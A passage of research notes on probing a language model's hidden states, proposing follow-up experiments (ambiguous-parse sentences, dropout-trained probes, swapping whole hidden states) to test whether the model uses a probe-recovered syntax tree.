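- **Other sentences.** In "even though the band left the party", the choice of parse affects the continuation without requiring a choice between "was" and "were". An effect here would be harder to explain by a plural feature.
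- **Dropout.** Training a second probe with dropout would help to detect redundant copies, although a linear probe can still edit only as many directions as its rank.
- **Whole hidden states.** Replacing them with states from an unambiguous sentence would show whether information at that layer can affect the prediction at all.

If replacing whole hidden states changed the prediction but editing them through the probe did not, the model would be using information that the probe's subspace does not capture. If neither had an effect, the layer or the sentences might be unsuitable, and the failed edit would be weak evidence about whether the model uses the recovered tree.
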